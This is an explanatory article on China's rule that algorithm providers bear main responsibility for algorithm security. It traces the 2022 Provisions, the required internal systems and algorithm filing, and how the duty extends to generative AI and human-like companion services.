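# China's rule that algorithm providers bear main responsibility for algorithm security

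## What does the rule say, and what does "main responsibility" mean?

In mainland China, a company that uses algorithms to offer an online information service must manage the risks of those algorithms itself and answer for them to the authorities. The Chinese name for this duty is 算法安全主体责任, "main responsibility for algorithm security". The word 安全 means both "security" and "safety", and Chinese regulators use it to cover harms to political order, markets and consumers as well as technical flaws.

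The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees all online content and also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping leads. On 17 September 2021, the CAC and eight other bodies, including the Party's Central Propaganda Department, issued a policy document on algorithms (the 2021 Guiding Opinions). On 31 December 2021, the CAC, two ministries and the market regulator issued the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (the 2022 Provisions), which took effect on 1 March 2022.

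The two documents differ in legal force. The guiding opinions are a policy document, which the nine bodies addressed to provincial internet offices, propaganda departments, police and other agencies with an instruction to carry it out. It contains no penalty for companies and calls on officials to speed up the drafting of management rules. The 2022 Provisions are such rules. As a departmental rule (部门规章), they rank below the statutes of the national legislature and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, but they bind companies directly and carry fines. China's Legislation Law bars ministries from creating new duties for companies without a basis in a higher text. Article 1 of the Provisions cites as their basis three statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and one set of State Council rules.

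### Who counts as a provider

The duty falls on the "provider". Under Article 2, in the bilingual text of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), that is anyone who uses "algorithmic recommendation technology" to offer an internet information service in mainland China. (DigiChina is a Stanford University project that translates Chinese technology policy.) "Recommendation" is a misleading word here, because the article covers five types of algorithm and some of them recommend nothing in the ordinary sense:

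- generative or synthetic (生成合成类), such as an app that writes product descriptions or puts a user's face into a film clip
- personalised push (个性化推送类), such as a short-video feed that picks the next clip from what the viewer has watched
- ranking and selection (排序精选类), such as a list of trending topics
- search and filter (检索过滤类), such as a search engine's results page
- dispatch and decision-making (调度决策类), such as a food-delivery platform's assignment of orders to couriers

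The list ends with 等, "and other such", so regulators can add to it. An earlier draft covered algorithms that give users "information content", but the final text has only "information". The final wording fits the courier's case better, because an order to pick up food is information but not really content.

Article 2 covers whoever offers the service, regardless of who wrote the algorithm. A shopping site that rents its recommendation engine from a supplier is a provider, but the supplier does not appear to be one if it serves no users of its own. The duty applies to services of any size, though the staff and technical support it requires need only suit the scale of the service. Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities" must also file with the CAC's algorithm registry.

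### From the Guiding Opinions to Article 7

In the Chinese text, point 4 of the 2021 Guiding Opinions is headed "strengthen the main responsibility of enterprises" and has two sentences. The first tells companies to set up systems for algorithm security responsibility and for science and technology ethics review, complete the internal organisation that manages algorithm security, search for and deal with hidden dangers, and get better at handling sudden incidents. The second tells them to strengthen their sense of responsibility and to bear main responsibility for the results of applying algorithms. DigiChina's English version, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), leaves out the ethics review system, so readers who rely on it may wrongly conclude that the drafters added ethics review later.

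The CAC released a draft of the binding rule for comment on 27 August 2021, three weeks before the Guiding Opinions. Article 7 in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) opens with the same Chinese words as the final version, that providers "should fulfil main responsibility for algorithm security". The Guiding Opinions use the looser phrase "main responsibility of enterprises".

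The list that follows changed between the draft and the final text. The draft required six management systems, in this order: user registration, review of published information, review of how the algorithm works (mechanism review), security assessment and monitoring, incident response, and the protection of data and personal information. The final Article 7 has eight, because the drafters added ethics review and measures against telecom and online fraud. They also moved mechanism review from third place to first, followed by ethics review, and required "technical measures" alongside the management systems. The remaining duties, to write and publish the rules of the service and to employ suitable specialists, hardly changed. The new order puts review of the algorithm itself before the registration and content checks that Chinese websites had carried out for years.

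Ethics review probably came from the September Opinions, since it appears there and in the December rule but not in the August draft. *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, a commentary that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in March 2022, confirms the addition and describes ethics review as an important aspect of how companies carry out their main responsibility. The commentary has no legal force and in places uses the draft's article numbers instead of the final ones, but the draft and final rule support its account of the addition.

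The Provisions still make providers responsible for outcomes, but they do so outside Article 7, the article that contains the phrase "main responsibility". Point 4 of the Opinions lists systems first and outcomes second, while Article 7 requires systems but drops the word "results". The word returns in Article 8, which requires providers to regularly check the results of their algorithms as well as the models and data, and forbids them to build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Other articles forbid particular results, such as rigged search rankings (Article 14) or unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits (Article 21). Under Article 17, a provider whose algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests must explain itself and bear the corresponding liability.

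Article 7 is ambiguous. It says in one sentence that providers should fulfil main responsibility, establish the eight systems, formulate and publish rules, and allocate staff. If fulfilling main responsibility is a separate duty, a company with all eight systems in good order could still breach Article 7 when its algorithm does harm. If the later requirements spell out what that duty means, only a missing or defective system is a breach. The Provisions contain no definition that settles this. The second reading seems better, because the CAC commentary treats a listed system as part of fulfilling the responsibility, and the separate bans on particular harms would be largely superfluous if the opening words already covered every bad result. The difference may be small in practice, because a regulator can always treat the harm as proof that some system was not "complete".

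### Where the term comes from

主体 can mean "main body", and in legal Chinese it means the "subject" that holds rights and duties. Translations vary. DigiChina's version of point 4 has "main responsibilities" in the heading and "primary responsibility" in the second sentence, while the English version of the CAC commentary has "entity responsibility". The Chinese term implies both a ranking in which others come second, as "primary" does, and a burden attached to the organisation itself, as "entity" does.

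The phrase "main responsibility" came to algorithms from other fields, and the oldest of its three main uses is in workplace safety. A State Council notice of July 2010 pressed enterprises to fulfil their main responsibility for safe production, and the legislature added the term to Article 3 of the Work Safety Law when it amended the law on 31 August 2014. Under that article, employers are responsible, workers take part, government supervises, industry disciplines itself and society keeps watch. Point 2 of the 2021 Guiding Opinions has almost the same formula, with government supervision, companies performing their duties, industry self-discipline and supervision by society. Point 4 also requires companies to search for "hidden dangers", a stock expression in factory and mine inspection.

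In Party discipline, the key text is the Central Committee's decision of 12 November 2013 on deepening reform. It gave Party committees the main responsibility for clean government within their own ranks, and the discipline inspection commissions a "supervisory responsibility".

Xi Jinping extended the phrase to website content at a symposium on 19 April 2016, when he said that websites should bear main responsibility for information online and that government departments should strengthen their supervision. State Council rules of 2000 had already required sites to stop the spread of illegal content once they detected it. Article 8 of the CAC's Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, in force since 1 March 2020, made main responsibility binding by requiring platforms to fulfil it in managing content.

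In all these settings, one body runs an operation and another supervises it, and "main responsibility" belongs to the one that runs it. The regulator still has duties of its own. Under the 2022 Provisions, the CAC coordinates supervision nationally (Article 3), regulators carry out their own security assessments and set deadlines for corrections (Article 28), and departments that receive a complaint must handle it promptly (Article 30). The Guiding Opinions encourage users to take part in oversight, and Article 30 lets anyone report a violation, but the Provisions impose no duty on users. The Provisions' chapter on legal liability sets penalties for providers but none for regulators that fail to supervise.

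### Main responsibility and legal liability

Chinese uses one word, 责任, for both responsibility and liability, which makes the two easy to confuse. Main responsibility (主体责任) is a standing duty to manage a risk, and it exists before anything has gone wrong. Legal liability (法律责任) follows a breach, and the Provisions cover it in a chapter of that name. Article 31 connects the two by allowing regulators to warn or fine a provider that violates Article 7.

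Breaching the management duty does not by itself determine a company's liability under civil or criminal law. In civil law, a platform is not liable for damages if it takes the necessary measures in time after an injured user notifies it. In criminal law, a company commits the offence of refusing to perform network security management duties only if it refuses a regulator's order to make corrections. Cheng Yiqiao (程伊乔, 2026), in *论信息网络安全管理义务的刑法评价及类型化展开*, a study of that offence, notes that courts have applied it so seldom in nearly ten years that scholars call it a "zombie clause". Cheng attributes this to the offence's reliance on duties from administrative statutes, which mainly serve prevention and supervision and are poorly suited to a criminal charge. Cheng proposes classifying the duties by their basis. Under one proposed class, a platform whose own algorithmic design creates or markedly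 increases a risk is responsible because it controls a danger of its own making.

Another difficulty is whether a provider must be at fault to be punished. The Cybersecurity Law obliges operators to act once they *discover* illegal information. In *网络安全行政处罚的归责原则*, an article on the grounds for penalties under that law, Yin Peipei (尹培培, 2018) concludes that regulators may punish an operator only if it is at fault. Yin found that regulators ignored this requirement in practice, partly from a habit of governing by special campaigns, and that the penalties became arbitrary. Article 9 of the 2022 Provisions keeps the trigger of discovery for illegal information, but under Article 7 a provider must have the eight systems whether or not it knows of any problem. The defence of ignorance that Yin wanted to preserve is therefore of little use under Article 7.

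### A vague duty or a flexible one

The case for doubting that "main responsibility" is definite enough to be a legal duty is easiest to build from work on content moderation. In *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思*, a public-law critique of platform regulation, Kong Xiangwen (孔祥稳) argues that agencies lack the technical means and staff to police platforms directly, so they impose duties on the platforms and leave the policing to them. But the statutes don't precisely define illegal information or the platform's duty of review. Kong warns that users may fall silent as the rules tighten, and that platforms, because they act as private companies, escape the limits public law would place on an official who did the same thing. Kong proposes refining the statutory duty of review and requiring platforms to protect basic rights. Kong writes about content, not Article 7, but the same objection applies to Article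 7, which requires a "complete" mechanism review without any standard for what a complete one contains. A company that cannot tell how much is enough has reason to do whatever the regulator last asked for.

Defenders of flexibility start from the same weakness but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that if officials understand a platform's systems less well than its engineers do, a detailed rulebook will be wrong or out of date, so the government should make the company regulate itself and supervise how well it does so. Scholars call this meta-regulation. *论互联网平台治理的元规制进路*, an article that applies the theory to internet platforms, gives self-regulation the leading role and has government step in to fix its defects, preferring prevention to punishment. A Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, adds a reason for placing the burden on the platform. Users may agree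 to receive recommendations, but the platform controls how it generates them and when, how often and to what effect it sends them. By analogy with the "controller" in data law, the commentary argues that the platform should have the "first and primary responsibility".

Liu Quan (刘权), a law professor, accepts much of the case for self-regulation but worries about its abuse. In *网络平台的公共性及其实现*, a 2020 article on the public character of platforms, Liu argues that their private power makes up for gaps in government capacity, and that lawmakers should match a platform's responsibility to its power and profit. In *互联网平台处罚权的法律规制*, on how platforms punish their users, Liu (2025) argues that this power comes from rights that users give up and duties the state sets by law, not from state delegation. If so, every broad duty such as Article 7 also expands what a platform may do to its users. Liu accordingly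 calls for proportionate penalties, minimum due process and courts willing to examine the substance of a platform's decision. Zhou Hui (周辉, 2024), in *双重秩序视角下的网络平台监管及其制度完善*, treats state law and platform rules as two interlocking orders. Zhou also wants duties divided more carefully between public and private bodies, and supervision that gives companies a reason to cooperate.

Whether China's existing rule is already meta-regulation is disputed. It closely resembles meta-regulation because it lists internal systems that the company designs and the state inspects. However, Dong and Chen (2024), in *Meta-Regulation*, present meta-regulation as an alternative to primary responsibility, using generative AI as their case. *State, Society, and Market* summarises their view as being that the Chinese model focuses on constraining the provider. The answer depends on how much freedom a company really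 has in designing its systems, which Article 7 alone cannot establish because the detail is in the standards and filing forms that regulators have built around it.

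## What must a provider build, and how does it show this to the regulator?

Article 7 lists eight systems that a provider must build but does not describe them. Some of the detail is in other articles of the 2022 Provisions, and the rest is in separate statutes, voluntary standards and the forms of the CAC's algorithm registry. Article 24 requires a provider to file only if its service meets the public-opinion test. Other providers must still build all eight systems but have no routine occasion to show them to officials.

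### Mechanism review and regular checks

Mechanism review (算法机制机理审核) covers what a company wants its algorithm to achieve and how the algorithm works. For a video feed, the regular checks under Article 8 cover the ranking rules, the trained model, the viewing records used to train it and the clips that users receive. Neither Article 7 nor Article 8 sets an interval or a method, and a company may have its own staff do the reviews.

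Reviewers can test an algorithm against the bans elsewhere in the Provisions. Article 10, for example, forbids a company to record illegal or harmful keywords among a user's interests and recommend content on that basis. Article 12 encourages but does not require companies to remove duplicate items, space out similar ones and make ranking rules clearer. (DigiChina translates 去重 as "content de-weighting", but it means removing duplicates.) Few of the bans contain a measurable limit. No article defines how many hours of viewing amount to addiction, so each company has to choose its own threshold for the ban on addictive models.

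### Ethics review

Article 7 required ethics review for 21 months before companies had a general national procedure to follow. The trial measures on ethics review (*科技伦理审查办法（试行）*) provided one when they took effect on 1 December 2023. Article 4 of those measures requires an organisation working in life sciences, medicine or AI to set up an ethics committee if its research involves "sensitive areas" of science and technology ethics, a term the measures do not define. Other organisations may set one up if they need it.

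A committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, specialists in fields such as ethics and law, people of different sexes and someone from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision. The committee normally decides within 30 days and rechecks approved projects at least once a year.

A company without a suitable committee may still need a review, which it must commission in writing from another committee. The measures cover projects that use personal data and projects that may create ethical risks for public order. Most recommendation feeds run on personal data, so a small developer can avoid the cost of its own committee more easily than it can avoid review. However, the measures apply only to research and development, and it is unclear whether engineers who retune a live feed every week are doing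 "development" each time. Article 7 is not limited to research and development.

Some projects need a second review by outside experts, whom a local or sector authority appoints. The 2023 list of such projects includes the development of algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and guide "social consciousness". This category resembles the public-opinion test for filing but is narrower on its face, because the list joins its two capabilities with "and" while Article 24 uses "or".

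On 20 March 2026, ten government departments added AI-specific rules, the *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）*. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported them in English. The rules keep the 2023 test for when a company needs a committee and add "service centres" that can review projects for companies without one. A centre may not carry out both the first review and the expert review of the same project. Reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. Under fairness, they ask whether the developer has taken steps against "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨), which is a fitting question for courier-dispatch systems. Reviewers judge whether measures are reasonable or sufficient, without numerical thresholds.

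An official explanation in 中国电子报, an electronics-industry newspaper, confirms that opinion-mobilising algorithms still need the expert review. But Article 26 of the 2026 measures lets a developer skip it where filing or approval rules for recommendation algorithms already require ethical compliance or subject it to supervision. A provider that has described its ethics policy in its filing therefore has a fair argument for skipping the review, although the measures do not confirm that the algorithm registry qualifies. Practice is still developing, and in May 2026 the industry ministry began a trial of the new arrangements in provinces with national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

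### The other six systems

The remaining systems largely repeat duties that companies have under other laws. For user registration, the Cybersecurity Law requires platforms to collect the real identities of people who post content, and Article 14 of the Provisions forbids using algorithms to register fake accounts.

Article 9 is unusually specific about how providers must check published information. A provider must keep a database of features used to identify illegal and harmful material, with rules for adding entries, and must label unmarked AI-generated content before passing it on. When it finds illegal material, it must stop transmitting it, delete it, keep a record and report it to the authorities. The article does not set an accuracy rate for the filters or a number of human moderators.

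The duties on **data security and personal information protection** come mainly from the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The second of these requires a company to assess the impact before it uses personal data for automated decisions, and to keep the assessment for at least three years. Article 17 of the Provisions also requires providers to let users refuse personalised recommendations or switch recommendations off, and delete the tags used to make them. **Anti-fraud** systems gained a fuller legal basis on 1 December 2022, when a statute on telecom and online fraud took effect. The Provisions mention fraud only in Article 7 and in Article 19, which protects elderly users.

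Every provider also needs a system for **security assessment and monitoring**, and Article 27 requires services that meet the public-opinion test to carry out an assessment under separate state rules. Neither requirement specifies what an assessor should measure. Jia Kai (贾开), a public-policy scholar, argues in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* that national bodies first set substantive requirements for assessing AI algorithms in February 2024, in a non-binding technical document on generative AI. The first requirements may be slightly older, since a voluntary national standard on assessing machine-learning algorithms is dated 2023.

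The *人工智能算法安全评估规范* (2025), a provincial standard from Sichuan's cybersecurity association, shows what an assessment can contain. Testers feed an algorithm slightly altered inputs and calculate how often these fool it. In the standard's sample thresholds for classification algorithms, an attack success rate of 5% or less earns the highest of four grades. A rate above 30% earns the lowest, and there is no failing grade. The standard also calls for activity logs, access controls and a way to return to an earlier version. Compliance is voluntary. The tests cover technical attacks, so a video feed could earn the top grade even if it kept teenagers awake all night. The Internet Society of China, an industry body, has issued a more relevant standard, the *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (2025), on how platforms should manage recommendation algorithms.

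For **incident response**, Article 7 neither defines an incident nor sets a deadline for reporting one. The Sichuan standard suggests that companies simulate incidents to test their emergency plans.

### Published rules, staff and technical support

Article 7 requires providers to publish their service rules. Article 16 also requires them to tell users clearly that an algorithm is at work and to publish its basic principles, purposes and main operating mechanisms "in a suitable manner". Under Article 22, providers must give users an easy way to complain and state how long replies will take, but each company chooses its own time limit.

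The Provisions require staff and technical support but specify no headcount or qualifications, so a small company can do less than a large one. The registry is less flexible. Liu Tianlong (刘田龙, 2025) notes in a study of the filing duty, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, that a company must give details of the person responsible for algorithm security and set up a dedicated body for the work. Even a small company that files therefore needs both.

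### Who must file, and when

The Provisions do not define "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities", so in practice companies use the definition in the CAC's 2018 rules on security assessment. That definition covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs, and any service with such a function attached. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can mobilise people to take a particular action.

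Lawyers at the firm Guantao, in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, advise companies to read this broadly, because almost any information service for the public might qualify. Guangzhou's city government goes further in its filing guide, the *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, and tells every company that uses recommendation algorithms to file. That overstates the rule, because Article 24, which is quoted in a comment left in the margin of the published file, is narrower.

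A provider that meets the test must file within 10 working days of starting the service. It has another 10 working days to update the filing after a change, and 20 to cancel it after the service closes. The process has five steps:

1. The company enters its own details in the online registry, such as its address, business licence and monthly active users, and uploads its statement on main responsibility.
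2. Officials check these details by hand. The company cannot submit an algorithm until they approve them.
3. The company describes the algorithm, uploads the remaining documents and identifies the products that use the algorithm.
4. The national or provincial CAC office has 30 working days to issue a public filing number or explain what is missing.
5. The company displays the number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the published information.

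Articles 24 and 25 set no time limit for approving the company's own details, so a company that first opens the registry on launch day may miss its 10-working-day filing deadline while it waits for approval. The process can also take longer than the 30 working days. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide from about 2023 by the law firm Zhong Lun, warns that filing may take more than two months because officials send papers back for revision.

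### The four documents

Guangzhou's guide lists a letter of commitment, a statement on implementing main responsibility, a self-assessment report and a text for publication.

Of the filing documents, the statement (落实算法安全主体责任基本情况) is the most directly connected to Article 7. According to Zhong Lun, it must describe the company's dedicated algorithm security department and its internal policies, which must cover at least self-assessment, monitoring, emergency response, ethics review and penalties for breaches of algorithm security. This list only partly matches Article 7, which does not mention penalties but also covers user registration, content checks, personal data and fraud. A company could therefore complete the statement and still lack half of what Article 7 requires.

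The self-assessment report covers a single algorithm. In it the company explains the workflow, data, model and any intervention in the results, then assesses the risks, describes its controls and reaches a conclusion about security. Article 24 does not require an outside auditor to sign the report. The text for publication is much shorter and gives the algorithm's principles, operation, uses and purpose.

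### A hypothetical short-video app

Suppose a company with 200 employees is about to launch a short-video app. Short video is on the 2018 list, so the company must file.

The company makes its head of content safety the security lead, with a department of six people. The Provisions give no way to tell whether six is enough. The department writes the five policies that Zhong Lun names. It also writes procedures for registration, content checks, personal data and fraud, because Article 7 requires these procedures whether or not the form does. Because the feed uses personal data and the company has no ethics committee, the company commissions a service centre to review the project.

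The engineers want to rank clips mainly by how long each user is likely to watch. For the mechanism review, the department examines this aim, the input data, the model and trial results. Testers watched for 65 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes when the app showed the newest clips, and some kept watching past 2 a.m. The reviewers worry that the design might violate the ban on addictive models. They approve a version that gives viewing time less weight, mixes in unfamiliar topics and suggests a break after an hour, and they schedule the next check for three months later. A stricter company might have rejected any increase over 50 minutes and a laxer one might have approved the first design, and Article 8 does not settle which of them is right.

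The company sends in its own details a month before launch and submits the algorithm on the eighth working day after launch. Five weeks later, officials return the self-assessment report because it mentions addiction but barely explains the company's controls on it. The company adds two pages, resubmits and receives its filing number about three months after launch. When it later replaces the ranking model, it updates the filing within 10 working days. It does not update the filing for the model's small daily adjustments, although the Provisions do not specify how large a change must be to require an update.

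### What the regulator learns and what the public sees

Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, studied screenshots in the registry's user manual and found that the regulator receives much more information than the public does, but apparently not source code. Some news reports had suggested that companies handed over their prized algorithms when the CAC published its first 30 filings in August 2022. The manual required companies to name the open-source and self-built data sets behind a model, give their sources and disclose any use of biometric or other personal information. Companies also uploaded the self-assessment as a PDF that the public cannot see. The manual listed further sections on the algorithm's strategy and risks but did not show their contents.

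Pekingnology's newsletter article *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* went through the manual field by field and differs on one important point, finding that the section on training data was optional. If that is correct, the manual shows what the CAC wanted to know about data sets but not what it received.

The public summaries give little detail. In Sheehan and Du's example, the social network Weibo says its list of trending searches is based on the sum of search, discussion and sharing popularity, multiplied by an interaction rate. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, gives more detail in the summary that Pekingnology translated. It describes a model that predicts whether a user will interact with a clip, and a mechanism that adds some random content to widen what people see. The summary gives no weights or test results, so a reader cannot check whether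 the mechanism works.

Sheehan and Du also doubt that the CAC has the expertise to understand everything it receives. They cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, Douyin's owner, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to officials. They argue that the registry still shows the CAC the gaps in its knowledge and gives it a structured way to ask for more information.

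By August 2024, according to Guantao, the CAC had published filings for 448 recommendation algorithms and 1,919 "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's overview, confirms that the filing duty remains in force, so the totals are probably higher now. The CAC keeps a separate list for generative AI services. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that 48 were added in January and February 2026.

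### Is filing a notification or a hidden licence?

Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, a departmental rule such as the 2022 Provisions cannot create a licence, which would bar a company from acting until the state agrees. A company that files a notification only informs the state of what it is doing.

In *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of administrative filing in general, Wang Youhai (王由海, 2023) classifies filings by whether they come before or after the activity starts, and whether officials check only that the papers are complete or also judge their substance. Prior filing with a substantive review is really a licence if a company cannot operate without it. Filing afterwards with a check for completeness is a notification. Wang also describes an intermediate type, in which companies may start freely but officials examine the substance later.

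Under the rules, algorithm filing is a notification. Article 24 sets the filing deadline after the service begins, and Article 25 lets officials refuse a filing only if the materials are incomplete. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, an article on filing for generative AI, likewise describes the authority's job as receiving materials and reviewing procedure. In practice, filing may be more than a notification, because officials who return a report for its weak explanation of risk, as in the hypothetical case, can call it incomplete while judging its substance. That would put filing for an ordinary recommendation feed in Wang's intermediate type. Filing for generative apps is closer to a licence because, according to Guantao, the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi and others refuse to list them without a filing number.

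Liu Tianlong reviews four positions on filing in the Chinese literature. Some scholars treat filing as a licence, because officials must accept the information before the product can enter the market. Others see it as official confirmation of the algorithm's status, and still others as a notification that leaves the company's rights unchanged. Liu prefers a fourth view, that filing is a "factual act", a step in collecting information that has no direct legal effect. But Liu also wants strict review and firm approval in advance, which would turn filing into a licence.

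Wang rejects the "factual act" label for filing in general, because a duty to report is itself a legal effect, and concludes that even a simple notification needs a basis in a law or regulation that ranks above ministry rules. Wang does not discuss algorithms, but by this reasoning Article 24 is a weak legal basis for the registry even if filing is only a notification. Scholars who hold the notification view add that a filing number does not transfer an algorithm's risks to the regulator or excuse the provider from later liability.

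## How does the duty apply to generative AI and chatbots?

A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China falls under Article 7 of the 2022 Provisions, because generative algorithms are one of the five types the Provisions cover. Regulators have since issued three more sets of rules for AI that generates content or provides companionship. These rules add to the 2022 Provisions without replacing them, so one chatbot can fall under all four.

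### How the wording changed

The Deep Synthesis Provisions came first. The CAC and the ministries for industry and public security issued them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. "Deep synthesis" (深度合成) covers chatbots as well as face-swapping apps. Article 7 copies most of the 2022 list of systems but puts user registration back in first place, ahead of mechanism review. It drops the requirement to employ suitable specialists and renames the duty as main responsibility for *information* security.

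The new name affects a company's duties more than the systems it builds, and those duties mostly concern content. Providers must check both what users type in and what the model produces (Article 10), correct false information (Article 11) and label synthetic material that could mislead the public (Article 17). The bans on addictive models and unfair pricing remain in the 2022 Provisions.

Seven government bodies then issued the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. Article 9 gives the provider the responsibility of a "producer of online information content", and the phrase "main responsibility" does not appear in the measures. Under the CAC's 2020 content rules, a producer is whoever makes a post, not the platform that hosts it. The Interim Measures therefore treat a chatbot company more like the writer of the chatbot's answers than their host.

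Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by retraining or similar means, and report to the authorities. These duties again depend on discovery, even though a provider treated as the author of its output can hardly claim not to know what it says. The Measures do not settle whether a provider is already at fault for an illegal answer it has not noticed.

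The third set covers AI companions and similar services. The CAC published a draft for comment on 27 December 2025. The CAC and four other departments issued the final measures on human-like interactive services as Order No. 21 on 10 April 2026, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. The draft included a main responsibility for the security of the service, and the financial news service Zhitong Finance reported the draft's list of systems in English. The final text keeps the duty, which GMT8 Press's *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) translates literally as "security subject responsibility".

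| Rule | In force | Responsibility of the provider | Systems shared with the 2022 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Provisions, Article 7 | 1 March 2022 | Main responsibility for algorithm security (算法安全主体责任) | All eight |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 7 | 10 January 2023 | Main responsibility for information security (信息安全主体责任) | All except security assessment and monitoring, which Articles 15 and 20 partly cover |
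| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, Article 9 | 15 August 2023 | Responsibility of a content producer (网络信息内容生产者责任) | No list, but separate articles on personal data, illegal content and security assessment |
| Human-like services, draft | Draft only | Main responsibility for the security of human-like interactive services | All except user registration and security assessment; adds network security and plans for major risks |
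| Human-like services, final | 15 July 2026 | Main responsibility for security | Includes algorithm review, ethics review and data security |

Chatbot companies still bear main responsibility for algorithm security, even though the Interim Measures do not use that phrase. Article 12 requires them to label images and video under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and Article 17 requires them to file with the registry that the 2022 Provisions created.

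The draft measures on human-like services covered any "emotional interaction" with a simulated personality, but the final measures require the interaction to be *continuing*. The final definition excludes customer service, question answering and work assistants that do not involve such interaction, according to 人民日报海外版's *给"AI陪伴"划定安全边界* (2026). A general chatbot that some users treat as a friend is harder to classify, because the definition is based on the service rather than any one user's habits.

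For the services they cover, the measures set specific requirements that a mechanism review can check. Zhang Wenjia (张文嘉, 2026) reports in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* that a provider may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. A provider with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must send a security assessment to the provincial internet office.

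A provider does not necessarily meet its duty by installing the reminder. Yao Rong, an education professor, told 人民日报海外版 that pop-ups and a minors' mode do not prove that a platform has done enough. Yao said it also matters whether the design draws users into constant interaction and whether the company acts effectively once it finds a risk.

### When one company builds the model and another sells the service

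Suppose a travel company puts a chatbot in its app and rents the underlying model from an AI developer. As in the case of the shopping site that rents its recommendation engine, the 2022 Provisions appear not to cover the developer.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions close part of that gap by naming a second party, the "technical supporter" (技术支持者), meaning anyone who provides technical support for a deep synthesis service. Main responsibility under Article 7 still falls on the travel company alone, but the developer must protect its training data (Article 14), regularly review how its algorithm works (Article 15) and cooperate with inspections (Article 21). Both companies must therefore review how the algorithm works, which makes sense because the travel company may be unable to examine a model it reaches only over the internet.

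Each company also files separately if the service meets the public-opinion test. Article 19 requires the provider to file and tells the technical supporter to do so "by reference to" the same rule. A developer with both kinds of business files twice. Baidu filed its ERNIE model once as a provider, for its own app and website, and once as a technical supporter, for products it sells to other companies, according to Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. (Bit Wise is a pseudonym.)

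Article 22 of the Interim Measures defines a provider differently, to include a company that offers generative AI through a programming interface, which is how the travel company reaches the model. The developer may therefore be a technical supporter under the other rule but a full provider under the Interim Measures, with a content producer's responsibility for the same answers. A developer with only business customers could object that it does not serve "the public", as Article 2 requires. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials read the scope broadly and sometimes include products meant only for companies, so that argument may fail.

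None of these articles divides responsibility between the developer and the travel company when the company's chatbot gives an illegal answer. The fault might lie in the developer's training data or in the travel company's added instructions, and the two may have to agree by contract on who bears the cost. The newest measures, which cover human-like services, have not solved the problem. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (董慧娟 and 汪彬, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find that they leave the position of the regulated party unclear, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

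### Algorithm filing, large-model filing and registration

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires services that meet the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment and to file under the 2022 Provisions. This is the only filing procedure in the written rules, but in practice the CAC added a second one for generative AI, which lawyers call large-model filing (大模型备案).

Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through both between April and June 2024. They described algorithm filing as largely a formality. A company usually completes it first, and for many products the matter ends there. For a chatbot or image generator open to the public, large-model filing follows, with a longer set of papers:

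- a security self-assessment
- the service agreement with users
- the rules for labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions for the model

In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that calls for at least 10,000 blocked keywords and at least 2,000 test questions. When staff check a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% should be acceptable.

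Officials test the model as well as reviewing the company's papers. The company opens test accounts for the provincial internet office so that testers can question the model before the public can. If the answers do not satisfy them, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside agencies for this work. The CAC has not published the test questions, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected the content of the answers to matter most.

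A service that calls a model another company has already filed can instead register (登记) with the local internet office, which is a lighter process than filing. A CAC notice of January 2025 limits this option to services that call the filed model directly, and requires them to display the model's name and number. By the CAC's count, 302 generative AI services had completed large-model filing by the end of 2024, and local offices had registered 105 applications during that year. The travel company would probably need only to register. Registration spares officials from testing the same model again for each app, but the travel company's own instructions can still change how the model answers.

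### Who decides that a model is ready?

Scholars disagree about whether large-model filing is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, says lawyers have observed that many companies now only register their security assessments with local offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, a co-author of the registry study discussed earlier, argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by refusing to accept registrations until the models satisfied them.

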